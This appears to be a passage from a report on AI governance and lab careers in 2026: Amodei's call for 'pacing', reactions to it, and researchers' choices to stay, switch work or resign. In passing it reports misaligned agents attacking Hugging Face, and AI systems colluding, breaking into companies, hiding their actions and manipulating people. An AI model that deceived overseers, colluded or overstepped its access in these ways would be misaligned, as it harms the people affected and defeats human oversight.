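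### The call for pacing in September 2026

In January, Amodei saw room only for a "slight moderation" in the speed of AI development. In June, he proposed that the government test frontier models much as it tests aircraft, and have the power to block unsafe ones. On 12 September, he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, which he calls *pacing*. Companies would still train models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had done so.

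He gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Companies and governments in the democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. The democracies would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

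Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leading laboratories had expressed support within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

Not everyone trusted the executives' motives for calling for a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), thought Amodei wanted to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Berkowitz also mentions that Anthropic rents a lot of data-centre capacity from Musk. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would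 show they only wanted regulation that suited them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and for that reason doesn't want the industry to police itself.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown would suit a company that is already ahead. But a proposal can benefit the person making it and still be right. Sacks's test is also harder than it sounds, because a company that slows down alone mostly hands its lead to the others.

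A joint slowdown could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down already amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

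On 29 September, President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Trump did not order a slowdown. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. Limits on speed, the most important part of pacing, are much harder to achieve with voluntary commitments, since each company has to trust the others to keep theirs.

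China was also unenthusiastic and called the idea a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported on 14 September. This is understandable, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. He also admits that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. However, after a state visit later that month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

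### What had followed by December

By early December, outside supervision had made more progress than pacing. Evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards to follow in January. Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. According to the newsletter Transformer, one would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

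In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and also delayed pretraining a model by six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. The estimates come from a model of AI progress whose results are very uncertain, and they assume the waiting period applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

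| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, a long delay to one activity can have little effect on the overall pace.

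Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first, he values the technology's benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

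Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and American companies might be able to take that time without losing their lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, much longer than the lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Developers fixed many of the lapses behind the July incidents within weeks, but they still have no reliable way to tell whether a very capable model is hiding its aims.

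Serious negotiations with China make sense on either view, and Amodei wants them. An agreement that takes two years to negotiate will come too late if governments first wait to find out who is right. Developers can keep building while governments negotiate, though each new model leaves less time to reach an agreement.

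## Staying at a laboratory, changing one's work or leaving

Few researchers control whether their company trains its next model, but they can all choose whether to help. Someone at a frontier laboratory who takes the risks seriously can stay in capability research and press for more care, move to safety research, join an outside evaluator, or leave and speak publicly. People with very similar fears made different choices among these options in 2026.

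### Who chose what

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stayed in capability research. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote in early September that racing towards AI that builds its own successors was risky. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. But he also thinks that making later AI safe will require more powerful AI, which gives him a reason to keep building. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

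Nicholas Carlini stayed in security research but changed which problems he works on. He used to spend almost all his time on established ones, such as fooling image classifiers with tiny alterations to images. By late 2025, he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. He measures how well models can automate hacking, and looks for ways to stop people from getting around a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. He leaves research on misalignment and extinction to others because he doesn't know how to do it well.

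Evan Hubinger, who already worked in safety research as Anthropic's head of alignment science, stayed at the company after publicly agreeing that AI could kill everyone. In his full statement, quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. The closest he came to giving a reason for staying was saying that he believed the company was trying its best.

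Joe Benton worked under Hubinger and left for METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that governments are unlikely to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Benton wants to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have more reason to deal with the risks.

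Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR, although he liked his job and had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives his reasons. AI systems had recently colluded, broken into companies, hidden what they were doing and manipulated people, and he thought nobody knew how to make AI safe enough to improve itself. At METR he planned to study what causes misalignment and whether existing safeguards are good enough. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that Bilal Chughtai left DeepMind at about the same time with a similar warning.

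Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and left the industry. He explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be taking.

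### Would someone else do the work?

Researchers often justify staying in capability research by saying that the company would soon fill their job. If a successor did the work 80% as well, leaving would remove only a fifth of the researcher's contribution. This argument is plausible for pretraining at Anthropic. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the company in May and was going to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. A company that can hire Karpathy can probably replace a 27-year-old with three years' experience, and software may do some of the work.

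But the same argument makes it easy for a *safety* researcher to leave. Let $V$ be the value of someone's present work (negative if it does harm), $r$ the share of it that a successor would do, and $W$ the value of the person's next job. Leaving then changes things by

$$W - (1-r)V$$

Suppose a safety researcher does 10 units of good a year and could do 5 at METR. If her successor would do 80% as much good as she did, the move gains 5 − 2 = 3 units. If her skills are so rare that a successor would do only 30% as much, it loses 2. If a capability researcher does 10 units of harm a year and his successor would do 80% as much, leaving prevents 2 units of harm even if he does nothing useful that year. So being easy to replace is hardly a reason to stay in either job, because it makes the next job matter more than the old one.

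The figure of one fifth also leaves out the time the job is vacant and the work the successor would have done elsewhere. If the researcher would have stayed for two years and the job is vacant for three months, the company loses about 30% of the contribution, not 20%. Suppose also that the researcher produced 100 units of work and the successor produces 80, but used to produce 75 at a competitor that can't find anyone else. The first company loses 20 units and the industry loses 95. Safety research can suffer in the same way when one laboratory hires from all the others. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and that he made this worse by joining in November 2025.

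People who leave also take knowledge with them. Benton knows from the inside how Anthropic's safety team works, which should help METR ask better questions, though he still has to keep the company's secrets. A pretraining researcher who moves to a competitor may speed that competitor up.

Finally, a departure can send a signal. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks published their own fears in response to Coxon's posts, which they probably would not have done if Coxon had resigned quietly. The successor's 80% doesn't include any of this.

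### What would show that influence from inside works?

People who stay often say they can do more good inside. Good evidence for this would be a decision that hurt the company's business and that it made only because its own staff objected. Small improvements that also help sell the product are weak evidence, because the company would probably have made them anyway. Carlsmith lists useful things a leading laboratory can do, such as setting good standards for the industry and showing the public how models misbehave. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing such things at a high cost to its business.

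OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to passing this test, since the company gave up a planned release after its own safety team found that the model fell short. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months earlier, and governments and customers were watching, so outside pressure may also explain the decision. The July letter has the same problem as evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that summer but would have had good reason to do so even without the letter.

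However, Anthropic employs many people who fear extinction from AI, and it still dropped its pledge to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, had spent years warning about advanced AI. So people inside a laboratory may have real influence and still replace a promise with a weaker one, if they decide that the old one was unworkable.

Because the evidence is so ambiguous, researchers can go on hoping for influence indefinitely, and each disappointment may look too small to resign over. Carlini writes if-then statements to keep his future self honest, and researchers could do the same for their own jobs. One might write, "If the company gives staff a model that failed its alignment test, or if my team still can't block internal use by June, I will leave." Giving a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI would help.

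Employees can also stay and speak publicly. Marks posted in a personal capacity, and by October staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Public statements are easier to check than private influence because anyone can see them.

### Taking part in a wrong that would happen anyway

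Benton describes the dilemma his colleagues feel. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the outcome matters, George should accept. Williams thought it also matters that George himself would be doing the work, against his deepest convictions.

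Another philosopher, Jonathan Glover, showed how weak the excuse "it makes no difference" can be. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes only one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Similarly, each of the 1,300 people who signed the July letter could truthfully say that one resignation would change little, but their companies would be in serious trouble if they all left together. They could promise to resign if, say, 500 others did the same, so that nobody would have to give up a career to little effect.

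Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic and help design Claude's character is a hard case because he accepts so much of the argument against it. He thinks that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic could play an important part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. One reader commented that his essay seems like a complete justification for *not* taking the job. Another complaint was that he could have worked against the companies instead, for example by promoting an international treaty.

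Carlsmith answers that restraint helps mostly by giving safety research more time, so somebody has to do that research. He also suggests, as a general rule, that a new employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. If the organisation does more harm than good, the employee probably will too, unless their own work clearly counteracts that harm. He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm but is less sure of it than he would like.

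By this rule, Hubinger's position is easier to defend than that of a pretraining researcher who shares his fears. Finding out how models deceive people can make everyone safer even if the company as a whole is dangerous, though it may also make the company look more responsible than it is. Better pretraining makes models more capable, which is what the researcher fears. Being replaceable reduces the harm the researcher does, but it doesn't justify taking part. That would require a positive reason, such as using the position to do something a successor wouldn't.

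### Money, colleagues and attention

All these judgements come from people with something to gain or lose. Carlini says that he would profit from the success of language models, and that he thinks he would have the moral compass to quit if their harms outweighed their benefits. Readers who know about his stake can discount his opinion, but they still have to guess by how much. When Nolan wrote about Anthropic in September, its shares were about to go on sale at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have $20 million in shares, and would lose $2 million if a safety scandal cut the price by a tenth.

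Carlsmith tries to live so that he could comfortably lose his shares. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* reasonably asked why he was taking them, since his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic's own employees receive shares, and some of them decide whether its models are safe enough to release.

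Evaluators also have incentives of this kind, though weaker ones. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses their models heavily and for free. It can also pay well. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) offered between $285,548 and $503,116. Dependence on AI companies for access is probably more serious. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR let the participating companies decide which of their non-public evidence it could disclose, although they had no control over the wording or the conclusions.

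Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees there have to stay for six before they own their shares outright. But Axios' *Scoop* also reports that he still has equity in OpenAI. A warning that slowed the whole industry would make that equity less valuable, while one that hurt only Anthropic might make it more valuable. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he means what he says, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

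Colleagues can distort judgement as much as money can. Carlsmith had heard complaints that Anthropic's staff suffer from groupthink and are too confident that the company would put safety before profit, but he couldn't tell from outside whether they were true. Newport suspects that many people in these companies hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, the agreement between Coxon, Hubinger and Marks is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Even if he is wrong, their opinions aren't fully independent, because they worked at the same company and watched the same incidents. Moving to METR only partly solves this problem, because METR recruits from the same circles. Carlsmith's precautions seem sensible. He published his main views before he joined, so other people can see if they change, and he means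 to stay in touch with people who disagree with him.

Leaving has rewards too, including attention. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the posts in which Jan Leike announced his departure from OpenAI in 2024. A researcher who resigned because the danger seemed exaggerated would probably not reach so many people. The public therefore hears from a skewed sample of those who leave, even if they are all sincere.

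### Were the September warnings too vague?

Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that some sceptics see such warnings from AI companies as marketing, and that Coxon denied his was a "marketing stunt". A better criticism is that his posts contained very little that anyone could check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he offered no documents and no examples of leaders ignoring a danger, and did not say what people should do. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear that would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, pointed out that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing that wasn't already public.

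Krietzberg is right, but there may have been no secret to reveal. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it would have to cut corners later, and that an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China was helping to justify going ahead. His claim that neither company acts responsibly therefore makes sense only if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. Anthropic defends its strategy openly, so readers can judge that argument without leaked emails. Forlini is also a little unfair about proposals, since Coxon did mention agreements between American laboratories to slow down, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable, though he gave no detail.

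Benton gave the public more specific proposals. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and let outsiders check that they do. Zoë Hitzig had also been more specific when she left OpenAI in February. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* describes her New York Times essay, which compared the company's mistakes with Facebook's. Legislators can more easily act on complaints like these than on a general warning.

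Still, the general warning had effects. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and within days called for pacing. It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused, because the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people. Forlini thinks the attack is one reason Coxon's posts spread so far, so the next person to resign may not get the same response.

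### What protects people who speak

An employee who speaks out may lose their job or shares, or lose a lawsuit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars a developer from punishing certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The act's threshold for a catastrophic risk is much the same as the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

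This protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It also applies only to reports made within the company or to the authorities, not to posts on X. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or other legal violation to the government, but building a dangerous model may not be illegal. European Union law protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, but it too mainly covers breaches of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect people nationwide who report serious dangers from AI, even if no law has been broken.

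Under American securities law, companies may not use employment contracts or any other means to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This matters more now that AI companies are selling shares to the public, because misleading investors about safety could be a violation.

Contracts can discourage people from speaking even where the law would protect them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists reported this, the company withdrew the threat and released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic also once used secret agreements of this kind, but Carlsmith writes that it has stopped making them and no longer enforces the old ones.

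He negotiated his own terms before joining. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A less well-known recruit might not get such terms. Ordinary vesting rules can also keep people quiet, even without a clause about criticism, because someone whose shares vest in two months has a reason to wait before speaking. A researcher who thinks that a legal race is too dangerous may have no violation to report, in which case the best protection is having enough savings to leave.
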